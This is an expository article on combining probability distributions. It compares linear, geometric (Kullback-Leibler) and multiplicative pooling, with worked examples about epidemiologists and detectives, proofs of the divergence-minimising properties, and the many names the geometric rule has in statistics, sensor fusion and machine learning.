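# Geometric (Kullback-Leibler) pooling of probability distributions and the double-counting of shared evidence

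## What does it mean to pool probability distributions?

Pooling probability distributions means combining several distributions over the same question into one. A government with a panel of climate experts has to do this, as does a network of sensors tracking one aircraft. Geometric pooling, a standard method, raises each distribution to a power (its weight), multiplies the results, and rescales the product so that its probabilities sum to one. The weights also sum to one. Statisticians usually call this logarithmic pooling, and engineers who combine sensor data call it Kullback-Leibler averaging, among several other names. Part of its appeal is that it protects against double-counting, in which one piece of evidence moves the combined distribution more than once because several contributors had seen it.

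Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, a survey from 2024, begin with three epidemiologists who study the spread of polio. Anya is 20% sure that polio will be eradicated by 2030, Bon is 60% sure and Carys 70%. Suppose a health minister wants one figure from them. Each epidemiologist is a *source*, meaning any person, model or sensor that gives a probability distribution over the possible answers, and the distribution that each one gives is a *report*. (For a yes-or-no question a single percentage fixes the whole distribution, since the remainder goes to "no".)

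Ideally the minister would collect everything the three have read and work out the probability afresh, but that is rarely possible. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022), a survey for signal-processing engineers, lists what the calculation would generally need besides the reports: how probable each source's data are under each answer, what each source believed beforehand, and how the sources' data depend on one another. Pooling needs only the reports, so it is easy to apply when the sources are sensors of different kinds, or when their owners will not hand over private data. However, whoever does the pooling does not know why Bon said 60%.

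### What a report leaves out

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should move a probability, shows how much this matters. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 (1 to 4), and 60% means odds of 1.5 (3 to 2). The probability someone holds before some evidence arrives is their *prior*, and the probability they hold afterwards is their *posterior*. The evidence enters through its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then reads

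posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who assigns a hypothesis a probability of 20% and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 goes from odds of 0.25 to odds of 1.5, a probability of 60%. A further piece of evidence, if it is independent of the first, multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio.

Elkin and Pettigrew do not say how their epidemiologists arrived at their figures, and the right combined probability depends on that history. Suppose all three began at 20%. Anya has learnt nothing since, Bon has seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, and Carys has seen evidence with a ratio of about 9.3. If Bon and Carys drew on unrelated studies, the combined evidence raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 6 × 9.33 = 14, or a probability of 93%, which is well above all three reports. If instead Carys has read everything Bon has read and a little more, her 70% already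 reflects all the evidence and is the right answer. If all three began at 50% and each found separate evidence, with Anya's pointing against eradication, the odds multiply to 0.25 × 1.5 × 2.33 = 0.875, and the answer is 47%.

The minister receives the same three numbers in each of these histories. A formula that uses only those numbers would give the same answer every time, but the correct answers are 93%, 70% and 47%. Every pooling rule therefore relies on an assumption, explicit or implicit, about where the reports came from.

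### Three rules

Write x for one of the possible outcomes, p₁(x), …, pₙ(x) for the probabilities that the n sources give it, and q(x) for the pooled probability. The weights w₁, …, wₙ are numbers from zero to one that sum to one. The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic mean of the reports:

q(x) = w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

The *geometric pool* is their weighted geometric mean, rescaled:

q(x) = c · p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ

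Here c is a constant, the same for every outcome, that makes the pooled probabilities sum to one. The linear pool needs no such constant because an average of distributions already sums to one. For a continuous quantity, such as an aircraft's position, probability densities replace the probabilities in these formulas, and an integral replaces the sum.

The *multiplicative pool* drops the weights. It multiplies the reports outright and divides by the prior, for the case where the sources all began from the same one:

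q(x) = c · p₁(x) × … × pₙ(x) ÷ π(x)^(n−1)

Here π is the common prior. Each source's report is the prior multiplied by that source's own evidence, so a product of n reports contains the prior n times, and dividing by π^(n−1) leaves it in once. If the common prior gives every outcome the same probability, the division changes nothing and the rule is a plain rescaled product. For the epidemiologists above, this rule gave 93% with a prior of 20% and 47% with a prior of 50%. Koliander and colleagues show that it is the correct rule when each source has its own data, independent of the others' data once the true answer is fixed.

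A weight expresses how much influence a source should have. With two sources weighted a half each, the linear pool is the ordinary average of their reports, and the geometric pool takes the square root of their product. Giving one source a weight of one and the others zero reproduces that source's report. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, a review for philosophers, call this an expert rule or a dictatorship.

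Dietrich and List define the geometric and multiplicative pools only for reports that give every outcome positive probability. Without that restriction, each outcome might receive a zero from at least one person. The product would then be zero everywhere and could not be rescaled into a distribution, a problem the linear pool does not have.

### Three suspects and two detectives

Suppose exactly one of three suspects, A, B and C, is guilty of a crime. One detective reports probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other reports 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Each report gets a weight of one half, and the multiplicative pool uses a prior of one third for each suspect.

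| Suspect | Detective 1 | Detective 2 | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

In the linear column, A and C each get (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35, and B gets 0.3. The geometric pool starts from the square root of each product, which is about 0.245 for A and C (0.6 × 0.1) and 0.3 for B (0.3 × 0.3). The three square roots add up to about 0.79, and dividing each by that total gives 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31 for A, B and C.

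The linear pool ranks B last and the geometric pool ranks B first, although neither detective thinks B the most likely culprit. The rankings differ because the linear pool works with differences between probabilities and the geometric pool works with ratios. Detective 1 puts A 0.3 above B, and detective 2 puts A only 0.2 below B, so A finishes ahead of B in the linear pool. In ratios, detective 1 gives A twice B's probability and detective 2 gives A a third of B's. The geometric pool multiplies these ratios to get two thirds and takes the square root, about 0.82, so A finishes behind B, with 0.31 to B's 0.38.

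Low probabilities therefore count heavily in the geometric pool, and the effect grows quickly as they get lower. If the detectives become surer of themselves and report (0.69, 0.30, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.30, 0.69), the linear pool stays at (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), but the geometric pool moves to about (0.18, 0.64, 0.18). Going from a probability of 0.1 to 0.01 is a small absolute change but a tenfold relative one, and only the geometric pool responds to the relative change. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to combine the predictions of several neural networks, describes the linear pool as a logical "OR" and the multiplied kind as a logical "AND". An outcome does well in the linear pool if some source finds it likely, whereas to do well in the geometric pool it must not seem very unlikely to any source.

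Reading the geometric pool as an "AND" can mislead, because a point only has to be tolerable relative to the other points. Suppose two sensors locate an object along a line, and both report a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on −2.5 and the other on +2.5. The linear pool has two humps, one at each sensor's peak. The geometric pool with equal weights is a single bell curve centred on 0, again with a standard deviation of 1. Yet each sensor's density at 0 is only about 0.02, compared with 0.4 at its peak. The pool peaks at 0 because every other point has a lower density under at least one sensor, and rescaling then raises the density there to 0.4. If one sensor is broken, the object is probably near one of the two humps, but the geometric pool puts most of its probability between them.

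The common prior also matters more than the table suggests. If the detectives' reports are still (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), but both began by giving B a probability of 0.5 and A and C 0.25 each, then each has found evidence that lowered B from 0.5 to 0.3. Dividing the product of their reports by this prior gives about (0.36, 0.27, 0.36), so B, who led the multiplicative pool, now comes last. The linear and geometric pools don't change, because their formulas don't include a prior.

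### With two outcomes, geometric pooling averages log-odds

For a yes-or-no question the geometric pool takes a particularly simple form. Source i gives "yes" the probability pᵢ and "no" the probability 1 − pᵢ. The pooled probability of "yes" is c times the product of the pᵢ, each raised to its weight, and the pooled probability of "no" is c times the product of the (1 − pᵢ), raised to the same weights. Dividing one by the other cancels c and leaves

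pooled odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × … × (oddsₙ)^wₙ

Taking logarithms turns the powers into multiples and the product into a sum:

log(pooled odds) = w₁ log(odds₁) + … + wₙ log(oddsₙ)

The geometric pool is thus a weighted average of the log-odds. With equal weights, the epidemiologists' log-odds of −1.39, 0.41 and 0.85 average to −0.04, which is a probability of 49%. The linear pool gives 50%, so the choice between the two hardly matters here, but it does when someone is nearly certain. Reports of 50% and 99% have a linear pool of 74.5%. Their odds are 1 and 99, so the geometric pool has odds of √99, or about 9.95, which is a probability of about 91%.

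Log-odds are a natural scale for this because they turn Bayes' rule into addition. The log of the posterior odds is the log of the prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 adds 1.79 whether the starting probability is 1% or 90%. Averaging log-odds therefore means averaging amounts of evidence, whereas the multiplicative pool adds them.

With more than two outcomes, the log of the ratio between the pooled probabilities of any two outcomes is also the weighted average of the sources' log-ratios. This is why machine-learning researchers speak of "logit averaging". A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the difference between two classes' logits is the log of the ratio between their probabilities. Averaging several networks' logits and converting the result to probabilities therefore gives their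 geometric pool.

### How far apart are two distributions?

Koliander and colleagues sort the arguments for pooling rules into three families, each with its own approach. The first is to list properties that a rule ought to have and look for rules that have them. The second is to treat the reports as data and apply Bayes' rule to them, which requires a full model of how the sources form their reports. The third is to find the distribution that is as close as possible to all the reports at once, which requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

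The usual measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

D(q‖p) = the sum over all outcomes x of q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(q‖p) takes the logarithm of the ratio of q's probability to p's for each outcome, then averages these logarithms using the probabilities in q. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p generally changes the result, so the divergence is not a distance in the usual sense. For example, with natural logarithms, D(q‖p) is 1.61 when q is (0.5, 0.5) and p is (0.99, 0.01), but 0.64 when the two are swapped. As (0.99, 0.01) is moved closer to (1, 0), the first value grows without limit, while the second approaches 0.69.

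The asymmetry makes sense if D(q‖p) is read as the *information gain* in moving from p to q. Someone who goes from an even split to near-certainty has learnt roughly the answer to one yes-or-no question, a gain of at most log 2, or about 0.69. Someone who goes from 99% sure to 50% gains more, because it takes strong evidence to make them take seriously something they had all but ruled out. *Fusion of labeled RFS densities with minimum information loss* (2019), a paper on tracking several objects with several sensors, also reads D(q‖p) in the opposite direction, as the information lost when p replaces q.

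Razafindralambo and colleagues note that the linear pool is the distribution q with the smallest average D(pᵢ‖q), while the geometric pool is the one with the smallest average D(q‖pᵢ), the information gain from the reports to the pool. This helps explain why the linear pool acts like an "OR" and the geometric pool like an "AND". D(pᵢ‖q) becomes large when q gives almost no probability to an outcome that source i considers likely, so the linear pool gives some probability to every outcome that any source considers likely. D(q‖pᵢ) becomes large when q gives substantial probability to an outcome that source i has nearly excluded, so the geometric pool gives such outcomes little probability.

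### One rule, many names

The linear pool is the older of the two. Dietrich and List trace it to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, "or even Laplace". Stone had in mind a group that must make a joint decision and whose members agree about what they want but disagree about the probabilities. In 1964 Albert Madansky, in a report for the RAND Corporation, proposed a requirement now called external Bayesianity: a group should reach the same result whether it updates on common evidence before pooling or after. The geometric pool meets this requirement. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) sorts the proposed solutions into a taxonomy and includes an annotated bibliography. Dietrich and List still refer readers to it for a comparison of the linear and geometric pools. According to Koliander and colleagues, when economists and meteorologists began to combine whole forecast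 distributions rather than single numbers, they worked on choosing the weights of a linear pool, and later work largely kept to it.

Engineers arrived at the geometric pool separately. In the 1990s Jeffrey Uhlmann, Simon Julier and others promoted a technique they named covariance intersection. Uhlmann's 1995 Oxford thesis dealt with map-building for autonomous vehicles. Data in a robot flow between many interconnected programs, and nobody can guarantee that two estimates arriving at the same point are independent. Each estimate is a Gaussian (a bell curve, possibly in several dimensions) with a mean and a covariance, which describes its spread. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the *inverse* covariances, so that more precise estimates count for more, and combines the means accordingly.

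Hurley (2001), in *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Covariance Intersection and Its Generalization*, a technical report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, found that this recipe amounts to multiplying two Gaussians, each raised to its weight, and rescaling. Nothing in the multiplication requires Gaussians, so Hurley proposed the general version for any two distributions and wrote that it "appears to be a new technique". It was already at least fifteen years old in statistics, but none of the report's nine references is about pooling opinions. Clark, Julier and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Object Sensor Fusion with Unknown Correlations*, credit Ronald Mahler, another engineer, with proposing the same generalisation first, in 2000, and say that Hurley derived it independently.

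The rule later acquired several more names. Engineers who thought of it as an extension of Uhlmann's method called it generalized covariance intersection, as *Robust Distributed Fusion with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2017) explains. Others call it Chernoff fusion, and *Fusion of finite set distributions* (2018) tentatively suggests that this is because one common way of choosing the weight in sensor fusion leads to the statistician Herman Chernoff's measure of the divergence between two distributions. To compute that measure, the distributions are raised to the powers w and 1 − w and multiplied together, and the product is totalled without rescaling. The measure is minus the logarithm of the smallest total that any choice of w gives. Battistelli, Chisci and colleagues (2011), in *An information theoretic approach to distributed state estimation*, interpreted covariance intersection as an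 average of Gaussians in the sense of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and Battistelli and Chisci (2014) used the term "Kullback–Leibler average" in the title of *Kullback–Leibler average, consensus on probability densities, and distributed state estimation*. Engineers eventually used the statisticians' name, logarithmic opinion pool, as well. *Distributed Bayesian Filtering using Logarithmic Opinion Pool for Dynamic Sensor Networks* (2017) applies it to a network of sensors and cites Michael Bacharach's work of 1979 for both the linear and the logarithmic formula.

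| Field | Names for the geometric pool | Names for the linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics and philosophy | logarithmic pool, logarithmic opinion pool (LogOP), log-linear pool | linear opinion pool |
| Sensor fusion and tracking | generalized covariance intersection, Chernoff fusion, Kullback-Leibler average, exponential mixture density, geometric average fusion; covariance intersection for Gaussians | arithmetic average fusion, minimum information loss fusion |
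| Machine learning | logit averaging, product of experts, exponential mixture | probability averaging, mixture |

Two of these labels, "multiplicative" and "product of experts", can mislead. Razafindralambo and colleagues use both for a formula that takes the square root of the product of two distributions, which is the geometric pool. Elkin and Pettigrew use "multiplicative pooling" for a whole class of rules that includes the geometric pool, while Dietrich and List treat the geometric and multiplicative pools as separate rules that suit different situations. Readers can safely tell which rule an author means from the exponents. If two sources both report 90%, exponents of one half return 90%, while exponents of one, with an even prior, multiply the two odds of 9 to 1 to give 81 to 1, or nearly 99%.

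## What does the geometric pool minimise?

Among all candidate distributions q, the geometric pool is, as already mentioned, the one with the smallest weighted sum of information gains from the reports:

w₁D(q‖p₁) + … + wₙD(q‖pₙ)

A few lines of algebra prove this and give the minimum value of the sum, which measures how far the sources disagree.

### The proof

Write Σᵢ for a sum over the sources and Σₓ for a sum over the outcomes. Let Z be the total of the weighted products before rescaling:

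Z = Σₓ p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ

The rescaling constant c is 1/Z, so the geometric pool, written g, is the weighted product divided by Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Σᵢ wᵢ log pᵢ(x) = log g(x) + log Z

Now write out the weighted sum of gains for an arbitrary q:

Σᵢ wᵢ D(q‖pᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₓ q(x) [log q(x) − log pᵢ(x)]

The term log q(x) is the same for every source, and the weights sum to one, so it survives the sum over sources unchanged:

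= Σₓ q(x) [log q(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ log pᵢ(x)]

Substituting the expression for Σᵢ wᵢ log pᵢ(x) gives

= Σₓ q(x) [log q(x) − log g(x) − log Z]

The first two terms in the bracket make up D(q‖g). The third is the same for every outcome, and q's probabilities sum to one, so it contributes exactly −log Z. Hence

Σᵢ wᵢ D(q‖pᵢ) = D(q‖g) − log Z

Only D(q‖g) depends on q, so we need only minimise that term. A divergence is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = g(x)/q(x) and averaging over q gives −D(q‖g) ≤ Σₓ g(x) − Σₓ q(x), and the right-hand side is at most zero. D(q‖g) is therefore zero when q = g and positive otherwise, so the geometric pool is the unique minimiser, and the minimum of the full objective is −log Z.

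*Information from coincidences* (2026) calls this the center-of-mass identity, after a fact from school mechanics. The average squared distance from any point to a set of points equals the squared distance to their centre of mass plus a constant that measures their spread. Here g corresponds to the centre of mass and −log Z to the spread.

The proof needs Z to be above zero, which means that at least one outcome must have positive probability in every report. Otherwise the sum is infinite for every candidate, so minimising it cannot select one. Vecer (2026), in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility*, shows that this happens with ordinary models in finance. A model of a share price that moves continuously specifies the price's volatility, or how much it fluctuates, and a complete path reveals the volatility exactly. Two models with different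 volatilities therefore give probability zero to each other's paths, so they have a linear pool but no geometric pool.

The exact formula for the minimiser also makes a numerical solver unnecessary. Abdelnaby, Honor and Leahy (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging*, consider robots that search for a moving target and can exchange probability maps only when briefly in contact. A general-purpose solver could minimise the sum of divergences, but such solvers typically keep every probability above a floor of about 0.00001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. On a map with 10,000 cells, the floor alone uses up a tenth of the total probability. The formula needs no floor and takes only a few operations per cell and robot.

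### Only the ratios of the weights matter

The proof assumed weights that sum to one. Suppose instead that the weights are any positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ with total S. Then

Σᵢ aᵢ D(q‖pᵢ) = S × Σᵢ (aᵢ/S) D(q‖pᵢ)

Multiplying by S changes the size of the sum but not which q makes it smallest. The minimiser is the geometric pool with exponents aᵢ/S. These always sum to one, so anyone minimising a weighted sum of information gains need not impose that rule separately. For example, weights of 4 and 2 give exponents of two thirds and one third. If the two detectives of the earlier example get a weight of one each, the total gain doubles from 0.236 to 0.472, but the pool stays at (0.31, 0.38, 0.31) instead of becoming the multiplicative pool, (0.29, 0.43, 0.29).

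The reason is the term q(x) log q(x), whose sum over x is smallest when q is spread out. Each source adds one copy of this term and another term that pulls q towards the source's report. A second source with the same report doubles both, so the same q minimises the total, and two reports of 90% pool to 90%.

The multiplicative pool has a minimisation of its own. The algebra above used only the fact that the weights sum to one, so it still works if some of them are negative. With two sources and a common prior π, take weights of 1, 1 and −1. The multiplicative pool then minimises

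D(q‖p₁) + D(q‖p₂) − D(q‖π)

Here, unlike in the geometric pool, the gain from the prior offsets part of the gain from the reports, so q can be further from the prior than either report is.

The same reasoning applies if someone enters one source several times. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that splitting a source into identical copies that share its weight leaves the geometric pool unchanged, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent. The same is true of the linear pool. If each copy gets the full weight instead, the ratios between the sources' weights change. For example, duplicating one of two equally weighted sources raises its share of the total weight from a half to two thirds.

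### Reversing the divergence gives the linear pool

Now swap the arguments and look for the q that minimises the weighted sum of D(pᵢ‖q). Let l be the linear pool, l(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x). For any q,

log(pᵢ(x)/q(x)) = log(pᵢ(x)/l(x)) + log(l(x)/q(x))

Average both sides using pᵢ's probabilities, then take the weighted sum over the sources. The first term on the right becomes Σᵢ wᵢ D(pᵢ‖l). The second becomes Σₓ [Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x)] log(l(x)/q(x)), and the expression in square brackets is l(x) itself, so this is D(l‖q). Hence

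Σᵢ wᵢ D(pᵢ‖q) = Σᵢ wᵢ D(pᵢ‖l) + D(l‖q)

The first term on the right does not involve q, and the second is zero only when q = l, so the linear pool is the unique minimiser. The minimum, Σᵢ wᵢ D(pᵢ‖l), is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the reports.

Gao, Battistelli and Chisci (2019), in *Multiobject fusion with minimum information loss*, name the two criteria after the two interpretations of the divergence. The geometric pool minimises the average *information gain* from the reports to the pool, and the linear pool minimises the average *information loss* from using the pool in place of the reports.

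The detectives' reports, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), allow a check of both results. For the geometric pool, the three weighted products total Z = 0.790, so the average gain should be −log 0.790 = 0.236 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) For the linear pool, the gain from detective 1's report is

0.35 log(0.35/0.6) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.30) + 0.35 log(0.35/0.1) = −0.1886 + 0 + 0.4385

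or about 0.250, and by symmetry detective 2's is the same. The losses follow in the same way.

| Pool | Distribution | Average information gain | Average information loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | (0.31, 0.38, 0.31) | 0.236 | 0.212 |
| Linear | (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) | 0.250 | 0.198 |

Each pool does better on its own criterion, and by the same margin of 0.014. The two margins are always equal. Putting q = l into the identity for gains shows that the linear pool exceeds the minimum gain by D(l‖g), and putting q = g into the identity for losses shows that the geometric pool exceeds the minimum loss by the same amount. The margin is small here, but it grows quickly as the sources become more confident. It is 0.24 for the more confident detectives in the earlier example, who reported (0.69, 0.30, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.30, 0.69).

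### The minimum as a measure of disagreement

The minimum gain, −log Z, is zero when all the sources report the same distribution and positive otherwise. For two equally weighted sources it is a standard quantity, the *Bhattacharyya distance*:

−log Σₓ √(p₁(x) p₂(x))

The geometric pool's minimum grows without limit as the two reports overlap less, and it is infinite when they have no outcome in common. It is 0.236 for the detectives and 0.763 for their surer versions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the linear pool's minimum, also measures disagreement, but it is bounded. As Vecer notes, it cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, for two equally weighted sources, because the linear pool gives each outcome at least half the probability that either source gives it.

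For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, the Bhattacharyya distance is d²/(8σ²). For the two sensors centred on −2.5 and +2.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, it is 25/8, or about 3.1. Their pooled curve, centred on 0, doesn't show this conflict, because two sensors that agreed on 0 would have produced the same curve. Only Z differs between the two cases, and rescaling discards it, so a system that keeps Z can flag the conflict.

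The identity for gains holds for every q, including the true distribution of the outcomes. Call that t, and read D(t‖p) as the error of a report p. Rearranging the identity gives

D(t‖g) = Σᵢ wᵢ D(t‖pᵢ) − (−log Z)

The pool's error equals the average error of the sources minus their disagreement. Heskes (1997), in *Selecting Weighting Factors in Logarithmic Opinion Pools*, proved a version of this for combinations of statistical models and called the disagreement "ambiguity". *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the decomposition to other measures of error, each with its own matching way to combine models. The normalised geometric mean matches the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

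We can calculate the size of this improvement without knowing the truth. But the improvement is over the sources' average error, and the best source can still have a smaller error than the pool. If detective 1's report is exactly right, detective 1's error is zero, detective 2's is 0.896, and the average is 0.448. The pool's error is 0.236 below that average, or 0.212, which is still larger than detective 1's.

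### Weights that put the pool equally far from two sources

With two sources, let w be the weight on the first and 1 − w the weight on the second. The minimum gain, −log Z, depends on w and is zero at w = 0 and w = 1, where the pool equals one of the reports. Choosing w to minimise the average gain would therefore always put all the weight on one source. *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (Nielsen, 2022) studies in detail the opposite choice, maximising −log Z over w. When the reports differ, −log Z rises from zero to a single peak and falls back to zero, so exactly one weight maximises it. This maximum is the *Chernoff information*, which gives "Chernoff fusion" its name.

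At the peak the pool is equally far from both sources. To see this, differentiate log Z with respect to w, which gives

Σₓ g(x) log(p₁(x)/p₂(x)) = D(g‖p₂) − D(g‖p₁)

The slope is zero at the peak, so the two gains are equal there. Their weighted average is −log Z, so each equals the Chernoff information.

If two sources report 50% and 99% on a yes-or-no question, equal weights give a pool of 91%, with gains of 0.39 from the 50% report and 0.12 from the 99% report. The Chernoff weights, about 0.62 for the 50% source and 0.38 for the 99% source, give a pool of 85%, with a gain of 0.273 from each. Nielsen finds such weights by repeated halving. The search starts with w halfway between 0 and 1, computes the two gains, shifts weight towards whichever source is further from the pool, and halves the interval again.

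The equidistant pool also minimises the larger of the two gains. For any q, the larger gain is at least the weighted average of the two, whatever the weights. Under the Chernoff weights, the equidistant pool minimises that average, and the minimum is the Chernoff information. So no distribution can be closer than 0.273 to both the 50% and the 99% report. Nielsen describes the Chernoff information as the radius of the smallest ball that encloses both distributions, with the pool at its centre. These weights may not be sensible in practice, since they give no extra influence to the more reliable source.

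### Scoring rules

Abbas (2009), in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*, framed the two minimisations as a decision problem. Someone announces a combined distribution and receives a score based on the Kullback-Leibler divergences between that distribution and each expert's. The best announcement is the geometric ("log-linear") pool if the score uses one direction of the divergence and the linear pool if it uses the other. The score depends only on the announcement and the experts' reports, so it measures how well the announcement summarises the experts, not whether they are right. Abbas also proposed a goodness-of-fit measure for how well each pool characterises the experts' distributions.

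Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, reached the same pools with scores that do depend on what happens. Under the *logarithmic score*, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a forecaster hires several experts, pays each one their own score multiplied by their weight, and then submits a single forecast for the same kind of score. If the forecaster submits the geometric pool, the profit when x occurs is

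log g(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ log pᵢ(x) = −log Z

This profit is the same for every x. In the two-detective example, it is 0.236 whoever is guilty. Any other forecast must give some outcome less probability than g does, and so earns less if that outcome occurs. The geometric pool therefore maximises the guaranteed profit. The linear pool would earn 0.357 if A or C were guilty but nothing if B were.

Other scores lead to other pools by the same argument. The *quadratic score*, which penalises the squared distance between a forecast and what happened, leads to the linear pool. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore recommend matching the pool to the score. They suggest the logarithmic score, and hence the geometric pool, for someone who regards 0.01 and 0.001 as very different probabilities, and the quadratic score and the linear pool for someone who regards them as nearly the same.

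D(q‖pᵢ) is the logarithmic score that source i should expect to lose by reporting pᵢ instead of q if the truth is distributed as q. The geometric pool is therefore the distribution that, if correct, would give the sources the smallest weighted average expected loss. The linear pool is the forecast with the smallest expected loss if one of the sources is correct and the weights are the probabilities that each one is.

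### A family that contains both pools

Both directions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence belong to a larger family, the *α-divergences*, indexed by a number α:

D_α(p‖q) = [Σₓ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) − 1] ÷ [α(α − 1)]

The formula breaks down at α = 1 and α = 0, but its values approach D(p‖q) as α approaches 1 and D(q‖p) as α approaches 0. Koliander and colleagues proved what minimises the weighted sum of these divergences, a result that earlier work had mentioned without proof. The answer is the *Hölder mean* of the reports, rescaled:

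q(x) = c · [w₁p₁(x)^α + … + wₙpₙ(x)^α]^(1/α)

To see why, let M(x) be the bracketed expression with its outer power. The part of the weighted sum that depends on q is then M(x)^α q(x)^(1−α), summed over the outcomes and divided by α(α − 1). At the minimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot reduce the weighted sum, so its derivative with respect to q(x) must be the same for every x. That derivative is a constant times (M(x)/q(x))^α, so q must be proportional to M.

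Setting α = 1 gives the linear pool, and letting α approach 0 gives the geometric pool. For the two detectives with equal weights, the family gives the following pools.

| α | Type of mean | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | root mean square | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 1 | arithmetic (linear pool) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| ½ | between arithmetic and geometric | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0 | geometric (geometric pool) | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
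| −1 | harmonic | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

As α falls, each source's low probabilities count for more, and B, whom neither detective had nearly ruled out, goes from the least likely suspect to clearly the most likely. Swapping the two arguments of an α-divergence turns α into 1 − α, so the geometric and linear pools are mirror images about α = ½. At α = ½ the divergence is symmetric, gain and loss coincide, and the detectives' pool is almost even between the three suspects. Koliander and colleagues consider values of α from 0 to 1 the most useful in practice.

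Every rule in the table is optimal under its own divergence, and the linear pool is also optimal under squared distance. The fact that a pooling rule minimises something is therefore weak evidence for it. The case for the geometric pool needs a reason to want a small information gain in particular.

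## Why prefer the distribution with the smallest information gain?

Engineers who combine sensor data usually justify this preference with the Principle of Minimum Discrimination Information, which Solomon Kullback proposed for revising one distribution given a new fact. Pooling starts from several distributions and has no new fact, so the principle does not apply to it directly. There are several ways to extend it to pooling, and each adds an assumption.

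### Kullback's principle

When someone with a distribution p learns a fact that p does not fit, such as the average of some quantity, many other distributions will usually fit it. Kullback's principle is to choose the one, q, with the smallest D(q‖p), so that the revision involves no more information gain than the fact requires. Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a US Naval Research Laboratory memorandum, credit Kullback with the idea but prefer the name "minimum cross-entropy". If p gives every outcome the same probability, this means choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits the fact, as measured by entropy. That special case is the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in the 1950s.

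Suppose a detective gives suspects A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a forensic test then convinces the detective that C's probability is 0.4. The test has no bearing on A versus B. Any split of the remaining 0.6 between A and B fits the new probability for C, but (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) has the smallest information gain, 0.311 nats, and keeps A twice as probable as B. An even split, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), has a larger gain of 0.347 nats because it also changes the odds of A versus B, which the test gave no reason to change. If the test had cleared C, minimizing the gain would give (0.67, 0.33, 0), as Bayes' rule does.

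There is a general solution. Let the fact be that some quantity f(x) has a certain average. The best distribution is then

q*(x) = c · p(x) · e^(λf(x))

where λ is whatever number makes the average come out right. To see why, take any other q that fits the fact. Since log(q*(x)/p(x)) equals log c + λf(x), its average depends only on the average of f, which is the same under q and q*. It follows that

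D(q‖p) = D(q‖q*) + D(q*‖p)

and the right-hand side is smallest when q = q*. Csiszar (1975), who studied the geometry of such problems, compares this equation to Pythagoras' theorem, with q* as the foot of the perpendicular from p.

### Shore and Johnson's axioms

Jaynes defended maximum entropy as the choice that is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Shore and Johnson also quote Benes, who used the method but called it "a reasonable and systematic way of throwing up our hands". Both remarks assume that entropy is a good measure of uncertainty. Shore and Johnson wanted an argument without that assumption, so they set out requirements for the method of revision itself.

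Shore and Johnson listed four requirements for a method of updating a distribution. The answer should be unique, and it should not depend on the choice of coordinates. If two systems are independent and the information about them is too, treating them separately or together should give the same answer. Information about a subset of the outcomes should also give the same answer whether it is applied within the subset or to the whole set. They proved that, given one starting distribution p and constraints on averages, only minimising D(q‖p), or something with the same minimum, meets all four requirements.

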